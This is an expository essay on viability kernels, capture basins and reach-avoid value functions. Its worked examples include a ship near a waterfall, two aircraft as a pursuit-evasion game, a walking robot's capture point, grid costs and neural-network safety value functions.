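In the sea that Aubin and his co-authors studied, the current flows north towards the waterfall at a speed of (144 − x²)/80, where x is the distance from the centre line. The ship's top speed is 1. The current runs at 1.8 in the middle and slows to the ship's top speed 8 units from the centre line. Within those 8 units, the current carries the ship north even at top speed, so the ship can sail back south only when it is closer to the banks.

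Because a ship can stay near the left bank indefinitely, the kernel with a target is larger than the capture basin. The computed map contains states from which the ship can survive forever but cannot reach the harbour.

They also computed the shortest time to the harbour from each state in the basin. This time jumps in places, so ships that start close together on opposite sides of a jump have very different journeys. Without obstacles, in a uniform current, it would vary smoothly inside the basin. From one of their starting points, the ship sails directly to the harbour. From another, it has to pass west between the two obstacles, head south along the left bank until it is clear of the southern one, and then turn for the harbour. From a third, further north, it first goes round the northern obstacle and then takes the same route.

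For states outside the viability kernel, a second function gives the longest time the ship can stay within the limits. The small river shows how little the two functions have to do with each other. For a ship 60 m from the harbour's bank in a wide reach of the river without the barge:

| Distance upstream of the harbour | Shortest time to the harbour | Longest time before the waterfall |
|---|---|---|
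| 79 m | never arrives | 89.5 s |
| 80 m | 25 s | 90 s |
| 100 m | 20 s | 100 s |

A ship steered to survive as long as possible points upstream and drifts past the harbour towards the fall, even if it started inside the cone. Maximising time within the limits is therefore a poor substitute for aiming to arrive.

Aubin and his co-authors turned each function into a pair of feedback maps, one giving the heading and the other the speed for every state. On the quickest courses the speed is always at its maximum, so only the heading matters. Another function gives the least effort, measured as the total of the squared speed over the journey. From 100 m upstream in the river, the fastest crossing takes 20 seconds at 3 m/s, an effort of 180. The least effort is about 166, at 2.7 m/s for 23 seconds.

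Capture basins can produce these functions too. Suppose the state also includes y, the number of seconds the ship has left, which falls by one each second and must not go below zero. From 100 m upstream, y must be at least 20 for this enlarged state to be in the capture basin, so the shortest time to the harbour is 20 seconds. If y falls at the rate v² instead, the smallest sufficient y is the least effort needed to get there. The book proves a general version of this for quantities, such as time and effort, that accumulate along the way, so a program that finds capture basins can also solve many problems of optimal control.

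### Scoring a course

Engineers often call the capture basin the reach-avoid set, and they compute it through a value function that records how comfortably a state qualifies. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, use two functions of the state. The first, l, is positive when the system is clear of every hazard. The second, r, is positive inside the target. Leaving out a discount for late arrival, the value of a state is

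V(x) = the highest score, over all courses from x and all times t, of min( r at time t, the lowest l up to time t )

A course's score is therefore the smaller of two numbers, one for its closest approach to the target and one for its worst moment with respect to the limits. The value is positive exactly when some course reaches the target without breaking a limit.

Suppose the harbour has a radius of 10 m. Let r be 10 minus the distance to its centre, and let l be the distance from the barge. If the barge is well out of the way, a ship 60 m out and 60 m upstream can get as close as 12 m to the centre, so its value is −2. From 70 m upstream it can get as close as 6 m, so its value is 4.

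The sign depends only on the target and the limits, but the size also depends on how the designer measured them. Suppose one course passes 4 m from the barge and 7 m from the harbour's centre, and another passes 2 m from each. They score 3 and 2. If the designer multiplies l by five, they score 3 and 8, and the order reverses. Both courses reach the harbour safely under either measure. As with the constant α in the driver's safety filter, the choice of measure adds a preference that is not part of the goal.

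The value also satisfies a recursion, which lets a computer calculate it one step at a time:

V(x) = the maximum over controls of min( l(x), max( r(x), V(next state) ) )

The inner maximum chooses between counting the journey as finished now and carrying on. The outer minimum caps the result at the present clearance.

Tabbara and colleagues point out that the usual grid methods, including viability algorithms, become exact only as the cell size approaches zero, and at any actual resolution they may label an unsafe state safe. Their method computes a lower bound on the value that holds however coarse the grid is. It follows the centre of each cell for one step, then draws a region around the result large enough to contain the destination of every other state in the cell. If the lower bound is positive, every state in the cell can reach the target safely. Together with the discount, the bound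 also gives a latest arrival time. The algorithm then splits and retests the cells it could not classify. They tested it on five systems with up to five state variables. The number of cells rises steeply with each added variable.

The matching upper bound, which can show that a state cannot reach the target, requires a finite set of controls. A ship that can take any heading would therefore get only the first guarantee, unless it were restricted to a fixed set such as sixteen compass headings. The method also checks the limits only at discrete time steps, so with long steps a ship could pass through a narrow barge between two checks.

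Vehicles in real currents have more complicated dynamics than the ship. In *Viability-based computation of spatially constrained minimum time trajectories*, Tinka, Diemer and colleagues applied a viability algorithm to an underwater vehicle that cannot turn sharply, so its heading is part of the state.

### Goals that end on arrival

Capture sets conditions only up to the moment of arrival. The household's winter goal is never complete, because a house that has stayed between 18 and 22 °C for ten years may still freeze tomorrow. A ship's crossing can be complete, and later events don't change that. Unlike Flint's builders, a crew whose only goal was to reach the harbour has no reason to return if a gust later pushes the ship out.

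Reaching the harbour counts as success even if the ship doesn't stay there, though people who want a ship in harbour usually want it to stay. In the river example, the current is the same in the harbour as everywhere else, so a ship that arrives and does nothing more goes over the waterfall 20 seconds later. In the sea example from Aubin and his co-authors, the harbour has a secure part, its own viability kernel, where a ship can stay. A ship in the insecure part is eventually wrecked, but reaching that part still counts as capture.

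One remedy is to make the secure part the target. In the river, no ship can stay anywhere, so the basin is then empty, and the task becomes possible only if someone adds a mooring to the equations. A second remedy is to write conditions into the target. If the tank counts as part of the state, "in harbour with 50 litres left" is a different target from "in harbour" and has a smaller basin. A third remedy, for conditions that must hold long after arrival, such as keeping the ship afloat, is to add a separate constraint set that takes effect when the ship arrives. All three remedies can be expressed mathematically, but only after someone has thought of the condition.

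A capture goal also has no deadline. Near the left bank in the example, where the ship is faster than the current, it can wait or sail on. Waiting keeps it in the capture basin, so it could wait forever and never arrive. A rule that keeps a system inside its capture basin therefore does not guarantee capture, except where something like the river's current makes waiting impossible. Adding the time left to the state fixes this. Each second of waiting then reduces the time left by one second, and when the time left equals the shortest time to the harbour, the ship has to sail at once by the quickest route.

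## Two aircraft on a collision course: staying safe against an opponent or chance

The current that carried the ship towards the waterfall did not react to what the ship did. Two aircraft near each other are a harder case, because a second pilot controls part of the motion. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) models them as a game in which one aircraft, the evader, steers to avoid a collision and the other, the pursuer, steers to cause one. Airline pilots do not try to collide, but an evader that can escape a pursuer can also escape a pilot who is careless or has lost radio contact.

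### Relative position and heading

Both aircraft fly level at a constant speed and can only turn. What matters is where the pursuer is as seen from the evader, so the state has three numbers: the distance x by which the pursuer is ahead of the evader, the distance y by which it is to the evader's left, and the angle ψ between their headings. When both speeds are 5, the dynamics are

x' = −5 + 5 cos ψ + a·y

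y' = 5 sin ψ − a·x

ψ' = b − a

The evader's turn rate is a and the pursuer's is b. The −5 comes from the evader's motion, which brings anything ahead of it closer. The cosine and sine terms come from the pursuer's motion. The terms a·y and −a·x appear because the evader's frame of reference turns with it.

Mitchell (2004) used the same game as a test case in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*. Both aircraft can turn at up to 1 radian per unit of time, and they collide if they come within 5 units of each other. American air traffic rules require a horizontal separation of five miles, so a unit of distance can stand for a nautical mile. At 500 knots, a unit of time is then 36 seconds, and the maximum turn rate is 1.6° per second.

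The unsafe set contains every state from which the pursuer can force a collision. The calculation starts with the states where the aircraft are already too close, at any relative heading, and adds more states as it works back in time. Mitchell found that the set stops growing after about 2.6 time units, or 94 seconds, so a pursuer that cannot force a collision within that time can never force one.

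The set reaches far ahead of the evader. Suppose the two aircraft fly straight at each other, and the pursuer copies each of the evader's turns in mirror image. They move sideways together, so only the gap along their original line changes. Even in its hardest turn, the evader advances 5 miles along that line before it is flying at right angles to it. The pursuer does the same, so the gap shrinks by at least 10 miles, and an evader that starts less than 15 miles away cannot avoid a collision. If both pilots wanted to stay apart and each turned right as hard as possible, a starting distance of 11.2 miles would be enough. The set barely extends behind the evader, because a pursuer at the same speed cannot gain on an aircraft that flies straight away from it.

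### Who has to move first

For two cooperating pilots, the right set of safe states is the viability kernel, since they can choose both turns together. Against an opponent, the safe states also depend on who can respond to whom. With u for the controller's choice, w for the opponent's, and D for a set of states, there are four conditions that the velocity at each state of D might have to meet:

| Kind of set | The velocity must be tangent to D for | Situation of the evader |
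|---|---|---|
| Viability domain | some u and some w | the other pilot cooperates |
| Discriminating domain | every w, with some u chosen in response | it sees the pursuer's current turn before choosing its own |
| Leadership domain | some u that works for every w | it must choose before the pursuer does |
| Invariance domain | every u and every w | nothing that either pilot does matters |

The corresponding kernel is the largest closed set of that kind inside K. Each kernel in the table contains the ones below it. Aubin set out the four conditions in *Differential Games*, a chapter of his 1991 book, where he called the first "playability" and the last "winability".

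The order of moves matters for a trolley on a two-metre track whose motor always runs at 1 m/s, forwards or backwards. The operator chooses the direction, but an opponent holds a switch that reverses it. If the operator can see the switch before choosing, they can always send the trolley towards the middle, so the discriminating kernel is the whole track. If the opponent can see the operator's choice before setting the switch, they can send the trolley off the end within two seconds, so the leadership kernel is empty. If the motor could idle, the order would not matter, because the operator could stop the trolley.

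Neither pilot gains by seeing the other's current turn first, because each velocity is the sum of a part that depends on the evader's turn and a part that depends on the pursuer's. Mitchell calls such systems separable. The heated house in changing weather is separable too.

If a system is not separable, the analysis must specify what each side knows. Mitchell and colleagues gave the pursuer a nonanticipative strategy, which can respond to the evader's current turn but not to its future ones. They thought that a pursuer who sees only the current state might be more realistic, but that case is harder to express as an equation. Their choice can only enlarge the unsafe set, so any error it causes is on the side of caution.

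It also makes the evader the leader, although they describe their unsafe sets as equivalent to discriminating kernels. The term is used loosely elsewhere too. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) defines the discriminating kernel as the states for which a control exists that keeps the system in K for every disturbance. This wording puts the control before the disturbance, the reverse of Aubin's order.

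### From pursuit to victory domains

The mathematician Rufus Isaacs coined the term "differential game" for pursuit problems of this kind in the early 1950s. He calculated the regions from which a pursuer can capture an evader. His work was largely ignored until he published a book on it, according to Bernhard's *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (2013).

*Victory and Defeat in Differential Games* (Aubin, 1988) replaces scores with limits in these games. Each of two players wins by keeping their own controls within bounds that depend on the state. A player "must win" if every course of the game respects that player's bounds, "may win" if some course does, and must lose if none does. There can be starting points from which either player may win but both cannot win together. The game between two aircraft is simpler in this respect, because the evader wins exactly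 when the pursuer loses.

Pierre Cardaliaguet then studied the discriminating kernel as the solution to a game in which one player, Ursula, wants the state to leave K and the other, Victor, wants it to stay. His 1994 paper, *A Differential Game with Two Players and One Target*, gives an example that shows the difference between responding to an opponent and predicting one. A point drifts steadily along a strip, and each player can push it sideways. Victor is stronger at first and Ursula later. Once Ursula is strong enough, she can force the point over one edge or the other from any position, so the discriminating kernel is empty.

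Suppose, however, that Ursula must fix her strategy in advance, as a rule that varies continuously with the point's position. Every such rule leaves some position from which the point can stay in the strip forever. If Victor knows the rule, he can steer the point to that position from a suitable start. He can therefore win from some states outside the discriminating kernel, but only if he knows what Ursula will do later. An evader doesn't know this, which is a good reason to use the kernel as the set of safe states.

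With nonanticipative strategies there is no such gap. The two players' victory domains divide up all the states outside the target, so exactly one player can win from each, according to the abstract of Cardaliaguet's thesis, *Discriminating domains in differential games* (1994). *Some Algorithms for Differential Games with Two Players and One Target* (Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1994) describes how to compute victory domains without following any course of the game. For continuous time, the method produces a decreasing sequence of closed sets that shrinks to the answer.

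### The Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation

Mitchell and colleagues find the unsafe set with an equation for a value function V(z, t), where z is the state and t is a time before a deadline at t = 0. V is the closest approach between t and the deadline when both pilots play as well as they can, minus the 5 miles that count as a collision. A state is unsafe over that period if V is zero or negative. The equation is

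∂V/∂t + min[ 0, H(z, ∇V) ] = 0, with V(z, 0) = g(z)

H(z, p) = max over a of min over b of p · f(z, a, b)

The function g is the present distance between the aircraft minus 5. At the deadline no time remains, so V equals g.

The gradient ∇V, written p in the formula for H, lists how fast V changes with each of the three state variables. The dynamics f give the velocity of the state, so p · f is the rate at which V changes as the aircraft move. The evader picks a to maximize this rate, and the pursuer picks b to minimize it. The Hamiltonian H is the resulting rate.

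Looking back a further short time δ changes V by δ times min[0, H]. If H is negative, the pursuer can use the extra time to get closer, and V falls. If H is positive, V stays the same, because min[0, H] is then zero. Without that minimum, two aircraft that passed within a mile of each other and were far apart again at the deadline would count as safe.

For the two aircraft the Hamiltonian is

H = −5p₁ + 5p₁ cos ψ + 5p₂ sin ψ + |p₁y − p₂x − p₃| − |p₃|

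The first three terms come from flying straight. The fourth is what the evader gains by turning, and the last is what the pursuer gains. Both are absolute values because each aircraft does best to turn at its maximum rate to one side, except where turning makes no difference.

For a pursuer dead ahead and flying towards the evader, p is (1, 0, 0) at the deadline and H is −10. Going back from the deadline, V therefore falls at first by 10 miles per unit of time, which is the closing speed. For a pursuer directly behind on the same heading, H is zero and V does not change. The turning terms are also zero at the deadline, since a turn does not immediately change the distance. They become nonzero further back, once V depends on the headings.

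V can have kinks, for example where the evader can do equally well by turning left or right, and V has no gradient at a kink. Mathematicians use a generalised solution, called a viscosity solution, that allows for kinks. V is still continuous, whereas the ship's shortest time to the harbour jumped in places. V also varies on the safe side of the boundary, so a controller can use it to measure how much room is left. Mitchell and colleagues count this as an advantage over viability algorithms, which give no information about states beyond the boundary. They concede that viability methods can handle extra limits on the state directly, and that some guarantee the direction of their errors.

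The numerical method for the equation has no such guarantee. Mitchell and colleagues checked it against about 240,000 points on the true boundary, which they calculated by adapting an exact solution from 1972. The average error was below 3% of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell.

### Recorded flights over California

Mitchell and colleagues also tested the game on recorded traffic from the Oakland control centre, which covers northern California and Nevada. They ran the game twice for each pair of aircraft, swapping the roles. The method reported a conflict if either aircraft was in the other's unsafe set.

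In about 1,600 cases it caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. One conflict was between a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco and one from Anchorage to Los Angeles. The controller had resolved it by telling the San Francisco flight to descend, a manoeuvre that the flat model does not include.

The three false alarms are good evidence that planning for a hostile pilot need not be very wasteful. Aircraft in cruise turn slowly, and the unsafe set covers only about the next minute and a half. The test is weaker evidence that the method protects against a hostile pilot, because none of the recorded pilots was trying to collide.

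### Brakes that might be weak

In the game, the opponent b could also stand for a gust of wind or an unknown property of the machine, as long as its bounds are known. The driver approaching the wall can therefore treat uncertain brakes as an opponent.

Suppose the brakes normally deliver 6 m/s², but the braking may be up to 1 m/s² weaker at any moment. The speed then changes at the rate u + w, where u is the driver's choice and w can be anything from 0 to 1. The driver can count on only 5 m/s², so the safe distance grows by a fifth at every speed, for example from 33.3 m to 40 m at 20 m/s. If the car is any closer than the safe distance, an opponent who holds w at 1 makes it hit the wall even with full braking, so the new curve of safe distances is the exact edge of the discriminating kernel. It is also the edge of the leadership kernel, since the driver's best response to any w is to brake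 fully. If the brakes deliver the full 6 m/s² throughout, a driver who brakes fully from 40 m at 20 m/s stops 6.7 m short of the wall.

Mitchell and colleagues call this treatment "potentially pessimistic" because it allows an unknown property to change from moment to moment, even if it is really constant. For the car this makes no difference, because the worst possible weakness is a constant one. But if a load is hanging from a crane, a wind that reversed in time with the load's swing could build up a large motion that a steady wind of the same strength never would. If an engineer knows that the wind is steady but not how strong it is, treating it as an opponent rules out states that are safe.

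### Noise without a bound

Aubin and colleagues call a system with tyches, such as the uncertain brakes, tychastic. If disturbances can be arbitrarily large but larger ones are rarer, a method that ignores how rare they are is not much use.

Suppose a strong heater brings a house back to 20 °C every hour, after which open doors and gusts shift the temperature by a random amount. The shifts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.61 °C. A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so the next shift could always take the house out of its 18 to 22 °C band. No state is certain to stay in the band, so the worst-case kernel is empty.

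The risk of leaving the band in any one hour is about 0.1%. But if the hours are independent, the probability of staying in the band for 1,000 hours is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 10,000 hours it is about 1 in 22,000. Over unlimited time it is zero, so an agent whose only goal was to stay within the band would certainly fail eventually.

The goal therefore has to change from staying forever to staying for a given time with a high enough probability. Researchers study such goals under the names probabilistic reachability and stochastic viability. With Pₙ(x) for the highest probability of staying in K for the next n steps from state x, the calculation is

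P₀(x) = 1 if x is in K, and 0 otherwise

Pₙ₊₁(x) = max over u of the expected value of Pₙ(next state) if x is in K, and 0 otherwise

The acceptable starting states are those where Pₙ, the chance of staying within the limits for n steps, is at least some threshold, such as 99%. The designer has to choose both the number of steps and the threshold, because the original limits specify neither. To have a 99% chance of staying in the band for 1,000 hours, the house needs a risk of leaving it of about 0.001% per hour, so the standard deviation would have to fall to about 0.45 °C.

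Noise also gives a reason to prefer some acceptable states to others, which the limits alone did not. A house held at 21 °C has about a 5% risk of leaving the band each hour, some fifty times the risk at 20 °C, the middle of the band. A designer who asks for the highest probability of staying within the limits at every step is maximising again, but one who asks only for 99% still has some freedom wherever the highest probability exceeds that.

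ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed, uses probabilities differently, to minimise an expected penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1 for an unnecessary alert and 10,000 for a collision. The system should then alert the pilot whenever an alert lowers the probability of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000. If the designer raises the collision penalty to 100,000, this threshold falls to 1 in 100,000. The system still weighs the large penalty for a collision against other penalties, whereas a constraint set rules out collisions regardless of those penalties.

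### Too cautious, or too trusting

Critics object that worst-case methods are too cautious, as the braking car illustrates. If the driver must allow for black ice that cuts braking to 1 m/s², the safe distance at 20 m/s is 200 m. On a dry summer day, that distance is almost always much longer than necessary. A driver who takes the probability of ice into account can keep a shorter distance in July and a longer one in January, when ice is more likely.

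Defenders reply that probabilities are useful only if the model behind them is right, and that rare events are the hardest to estimate. If the true standard deviation in the house example were 0.8 °C instead of 0.61, the risk per hour would rise from 0.1% to 1.2%, and the chance of lasting 1,000 hours would fall from 37% to about four in a million. Measuring the overall risk correctly would not be enough either. If the same 0.1% of hours were bad but came in storms of ten at a time, the chance of lasting 1,000 hours would be about 90%, because there would be far fewer storms than bad hours.

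The reply is strong, but worst-case methods also need a trusted model, because their bounds must be right. A car whose brakes are weaker than the assumed minimum can still hit the wall. Bounds are often easier to justify than probabilities, because nobody has to know how often each disturbance occurs. This is one reason the game works well for aircraft, since the limits on how fast an airliner can turn come from its design and change little from day to day.

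When roads may be icy, a bound on braking that covers every road is too cautious for most of them. A designer can instead choose a bound that the brakes will meet with, say, 99.9% probability and calculate the worst-case kernel for that bound. Inside the kernel, the car is safe however the brakes behave, as long as they meet the bound. The designer needs the probability model only to estimate how often the brakes fall below the bound.

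## A walking robot: what it costs to compute the safe states

Three numbers were enough to describe the two aircraft, so a computer could calculate their unsafe set on a grid. A humanoid robot with 30 joints needs 72: an angle for each joint, six numbers for the position and orientation of its trunk, and the rate of change of all 36. Its limit is simply that it must not fall over. But no computer could calculate the viability kernel for 72 numbers on a grid, so engineers use a simpler model of the robot, approximate the kernel, or both.

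### Deleting states until nothing changes

The standard algorithm works in discrete time. Each state has a list of successors, the states that the system can be in one time step later. The algorithm starts with the whole constraint set and deletes every state whose successors all lie outside it. It repeats this with each smaller set until a pass deletes nothing. Aubin and colleagues credit this viability kernel algorithm to Patrick Saint-Pierre, who published it in 1994.

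Suppose K has five states:

| State | Successors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | stays |
| B | C | deleted in pass 2 |
| C | outside K | deleted in pass 1 |
| D | A, B | stays |
| E | B, C | deleted in pass 3 |

The first pass deletes C because its only move leads out of K. The second deletes B, which can only move to C. The third deletes E, which can only move to B or C, and the fourth deletes nothing. The system can stay at A forever and can move from D to A, so the viability kernel contains A and D. From either state, the regulation map allows only the move to A.

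If an opponent chose the moves, the algorithm would delete a state as soon as any of its successors lay outside the set. It would delete C first, then B and E, then A and D, leaving no states.

With finitely many states, the algorithm always stops and its answer is exact. Discrete time also removes the state of the car one millimetre from the wall at 20 m/s, which passed the tangency condition. With a time step of a tenth of a second, the car's next state is beyond the wall, so the algorithm deletes its current state on the first pass.

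An engineer could instead simulate the system from every starting state and see whether it leaves K. Aubin and colleagues point out that these "shooting methods" need much less memory but a lot of time, because each starting state has a huge number of possible evolutions when there are controls to choose. A simulation also has to end, and a robot that stays up for a simulated hour might fall in the next minute. By contrast, a state that remains after the deletions has a successor that also remains, and so on forever.

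### What a grid costs

To use the algorithm on a machine with continuous motion, an engineer divides the state space into a grid and treats each grid point as one state. With 100 points per state variable and 4 bytes for each point, the memory needed is:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 4 MB |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 MB |
| 5 | 10 billion | 40 GB |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 TB |

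Each additional variable multiplies the amount of computation by 100. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. For the robot's 72 variables, the grid would have 10¹⁴⁴ points, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A coarser grid hardly helps, because ten points per variable would still give 10⁷² points.

Aubin and colleagues put the practical limit at four or five state variables. Storing the regulation map takes even more memory, since its table has extra dimensions for the controls. Once the map is stored, steering takes little computation, because the controller only has to look up the current state.

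### The capture point

Engineers who want to keep a robot upright often replace it with an inverted pendulum, a single mass that moves at a constant height on a weightless leg. If the body is at x, moving at speed v, and the foot is at p, gravity accelerates the body away from the foot:

v' = (g / height) × (x − p)

Here g is 9.81 m/s². The capture point is the place where the robot must put its foot in order to come to rest above it:

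c = x + v √(height / g)

At a speed of 1 m/s and a height of 1 m, the foot must land 0.32 m ahead of the body. With ω = √(g / height), which is 3.13 per second here, the equations of motion become

c' = ω(c − p)

x' = ω(c − x)

The capture point moves away from the foot, doubling the gap between them every 0.22 seconds, and the body follows the capture point. If the foot lands exactly on the capture point, the gap is zero, so the capture point stays still and the body settles above it. If the foot lands short, the robot keeps falling forwards.

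The pendulum has two state variables, but the distance between the foot and the capture point is enough to determine whether the robot can stay up. A real foot gives some leeway, since the robot can shift its weight towards its toes. If the toes are 0.15 m ahead of the ankle, the robot can balance without taking a step until the capture point passes them. If its body is above the ankle, it can therefore stop from any forward speed up to 0.47 m/s.

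Beyond that it has to step, which takes time. Suppose a robot with point feet moves at 1 m/s directly above its foot and needs 0.3 seconds to swing its other leg forward. In that time, the distance from its foot to the point where it would have to step to stop grows from 0.32 m to 0.82 m. If its longest step is 0.7 m, it cannot stop in one step.

It may still be able to stop in two. If it steps every 0.3 seconds, the gap grows by a factor of 2.56 between landings and each step then reduces it by up to 0.7 m:

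new gap = 2.56 × old gap − step length

The largest gap the robot can sustain forever is 0.7/1.56, or 0.449 m, because a full step exactly restores it. This gap is the edge of the viability kernel for forward falls and corresponds to a speed of 1.4 m/s with the body directly above the foot.

The kernel algorithm approaches this edge from outside. If K contains every gap up to 0.7 m, the first four passes reduce the limit to 0.55, 0.49, 0.46 and 0.45 m. Because the states are continuous, every pass leaves some gaps from which the robot will fall, so the algorithm never finishes.

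The backwards procedure from the river problem approaches the same edge from inside. The robot can stop in one step from gaps of up to 0.27 m, in two steps from up to 0.38 m, and in three from up to 0.42 m. These sets never include a gap from which the robot must fall, so an engineer who has to end the calculation early can rely on them. After three rounds of each calculation, the edge must lie between 0.42 and 0.46 m.

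### What the pendulum leaves out

The pendulum's kernel can be wrong in both directions, so it is not a safe approximation of the robot's own kernel. It excludes some safe states, because a real robot can save itself by swinging its arms or bending sharply at the hips, and the pendulum cannot. It includes some states from which the robot can fall, because a real foot can slip, a motor may be too weak to swing the leg in time, and the legs may collide. The model also assumes a constant height, so it does not cover stairs, jumps or stumbles that bend the knees.

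One remedy is to treat everything the model leaves out as a disturbance. Suppose these effects can change the capture point's velocity by at most 0.1 m/s in either direction. A robot balancing on one foot must then keep its capture point at least 0.1/3.13 m, or about 3 cm, behind its toes instead of letting it reach them. This gives a guarantee for the full robot only if the bound is right, and finding the bound requires knowledge of the robot that the simplified model was meant to make unnecessary.

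### How a grid can count a fall as safe

Rounding can make the answer wrong even for a model as small as the pendulum. Suppose the robot is balancing on one foot, with its toes 15 cm ahead of the ankle. The grid has a point every 2 cm, the time step is 0.1 seconds, and the computer rounds each successor to the nearest grid point.

A capture point at 16 cm is 1 cm beyond the toes, so the robot will fall unless it steps. In one time step that 1 cm grows to 1.4 cm, which puts the capture point at 16.4 cm, and the computer rounds it back to 16 cm. On the grid, the state is its own successor, so the algorithm never deletes it.

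A shorter time step makes this worse. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the capture point moves less in each one, so 18 cm and 20 cm now also round back to themselves. The error disappears only if the grid spacing shrinks faster than the time step. Tabbara and colleagues cite a result of this kind, in which the error of one family of methods is proportional to the grid spacing divided by the time step.

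Under suitable conditions the computed kernels still converge to the true one, but any particular grid can err on either side of the edge.

The choice of time-stepped model matters too. Aubin and colleagues illustrate this with an equation for population growth, x' = rx(1 − x), where x is the population as a fraction of its maximum. A population that starts between 0 and 1 stays there. But when r is 5, the similar-looking rule that sets the next value to rx(1 − x) takes a population of 0.5 to 1.25, and its kernel for the range 0 to 1 is a Cantor set, which contains no intervals. A proper time step adds a small change to the current value, and the whole range stays viable.

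### Splitting the problem and bracketing the answer

If a large system consists of smaller parts with separate dynamics, controls and limits, its kernel consists of every combination of one state from each part's kernel. A six-variable system that splits into two three-variable halves then needs two 4 MB grids instead of one 4 TB grid.

The condition on the controls is easy to overlook. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, the 2013 paper on decomposition, gives an example with two variables and one control u between −1 and 1:

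x₁' = x₁ + u

x₂' = x₂ − u

Both variables must stay between −1 and 1. Each can do so when considered separately, so combining the two small kernels gives the whole square. But at the corner (1, 1), the first variable can stay within its limits only if u = −1, and the second only if u = 1. Adding the equations shows that x₁ + x₂ grows at a rate equal to itself, whatever u is, so the system eventually leaves the square unless this sum is exactly zero. The true kernel is only the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 0 across the square.

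The pendulum model nearly meets the conditions, because its forward and sideways motions obey separate equations. Both motions use the same leg, however, and a leg that reaches far forward cannot reach as far sideways. An engineer can restore the separation by allowing only steps inside a rectangle that the leg can always reach. This rules out some possible steps, so the resulting kernel may leave out some safe states, but every state in it is safe.

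When one part of a system affects another, an engineer can treat its influence as a disturbance and still guarantee safety. But the stronger the influence, the more safe states this method excludes. For the whole robot, the loss is likely to be severe, since moving almost any joint pushes on the rest of the body.

Other systems allow a shortcut because one control is always best. The car was like this, since full braking was at least as good as anything else from every dangerous state. De Lara, Gajardo and Vicencio (2020), in *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders*, extend this idea to systems where a better starting state always leads to a better later state. Under further conditions on the limits, considering only a smaller set of controls gives the same kernel. They apply this to the release of mosquitoes carrying a bacterium that makes them worse at transmitting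 dengue. A walking robot's states can't be ranked this way, because leaning further forward helps when it is falling backward and hurts when it is falling forward.

For small systems without such structure, interval methods can certify the result. Lhommeau and colleagues used ranges of numbers to bound a capture basin from inside and outside. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016) extended this to kernels in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*. They started with small regions that are certain to be viable, like the states in which the robot can stand still. Any state that can reach such a region without leaving K is also viable, so they grew the regions backwards. At the same time, they deleted boxes of states from which every control leads out of K.

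The test case was a car on a hilly road with a cliff at each end, a system with only two state variables. Finding the starting regions took 10 seconds, and the rest of the calculation took an hour and 23 minutes.

Ten years later, Tabbara and colleagues got somewhat further with a method that follows whole cells rather than single points. It classified 97.7% of the state space with certainty for a system with two variables, 88.0% with three and 94.3% with four. With five variables, it had classified 11.5% after eight rounds of refinement, and the laptop's 18 GB of memory ran out in the ninth.

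### Replacing the grid with a neural network

A neural network can represent the value function V without a grid. It takes the state and the time remaining as inputs and outputs V, and its memory use depends on its size. Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced this approach, called DeepReach, in 2021.

Training doesn't need examples of correct values. The computer picks random states and times, calculates how far the network's output is from satisfying the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation there (the residual), and adjusts the network to reduce it. Training starts near the deadline, where V is known, and gradually moves to longer horizons. According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), the amount of data needed to accurately find the edge of the safe set grows with the complexity of the system.

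The residual is never exactly zero everywhere, and DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) explains that a residual of one sign makes V too low, so the network only misses some safe states. A residual of the other sign can make V too high, and the network then labels unsafe states safe.

Their method is designed to err on the side of caution. The network is built so that V can never exceed the system's present margin, and it is trained to push the residual a small amount ε past zero in the safe direction. A further penalty keeps the network from learning to classify every state as unsafe.

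If training succeeded perfectly, V would be too low by at most ε times the horizon. One test is the game between two aircraft, scaled so that the collision radius is 0.25 and the horizon is 1. With ε = 0.05, the method would underestimate the closest approach by at most a fifth of the collision radius. The margin also protects against errors in the aircraft model, up to a limit that grows with ε.

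Training leaves some error, but an engineer can correct for the largest remaining error. If the residual never exceeds zero by more than δ, then every state whose V is above δ times the horizon is safe. The engineer can check the residual at only a finite number of points, so the guarantee is probabilistic, as Givens and colleagues acknowledge.

They compared their method with DeepReach and another of its successors on systems with 3, 6, 9 and 13 state variables, the largest being a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers). Their method had the lowest rate of unsafe states labelled safe. It also had the lowest rate of collisions when the network served as a safety filter, while intervening only slightly more often than the others. When the methods were compared at equal rates of unsafe states labelled safe, its unsafe sets were smaller, so it was not simply labelling more states unsafe.

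### Learning safety from experience

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, and the part that estimates how good each state is is known as a critic. A safety critic estimates the lowest margin l that the system will reach if it acts as safely as it can:

V(x) = min( l(x), the highest V among the next states )

Training repeatedly replaces V with the right-hand side. Unfortunately, this equation has many solutions. If l is never below −1, then V = −5 for every state also satisfies it, and would mean that nothing is safe. Researchers therefore usually add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, as Jaime Fisac and colleagues did in 2019. A common form is

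V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min( l(x), the highest V among the next states )

This equation has only one solution, but it isn't quite the right one. Suppose a robot is certain to fall in n steps, and l is 1 until then and −1 from the fall onwards. Then V = 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, V is positive whenever the fall is at least 69 steps away, so a robot that makes 50 decisions a second counts as safe until about 1.4 seconds before it falls. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the warning to about 14 seconds, but makes training slower and less stable.

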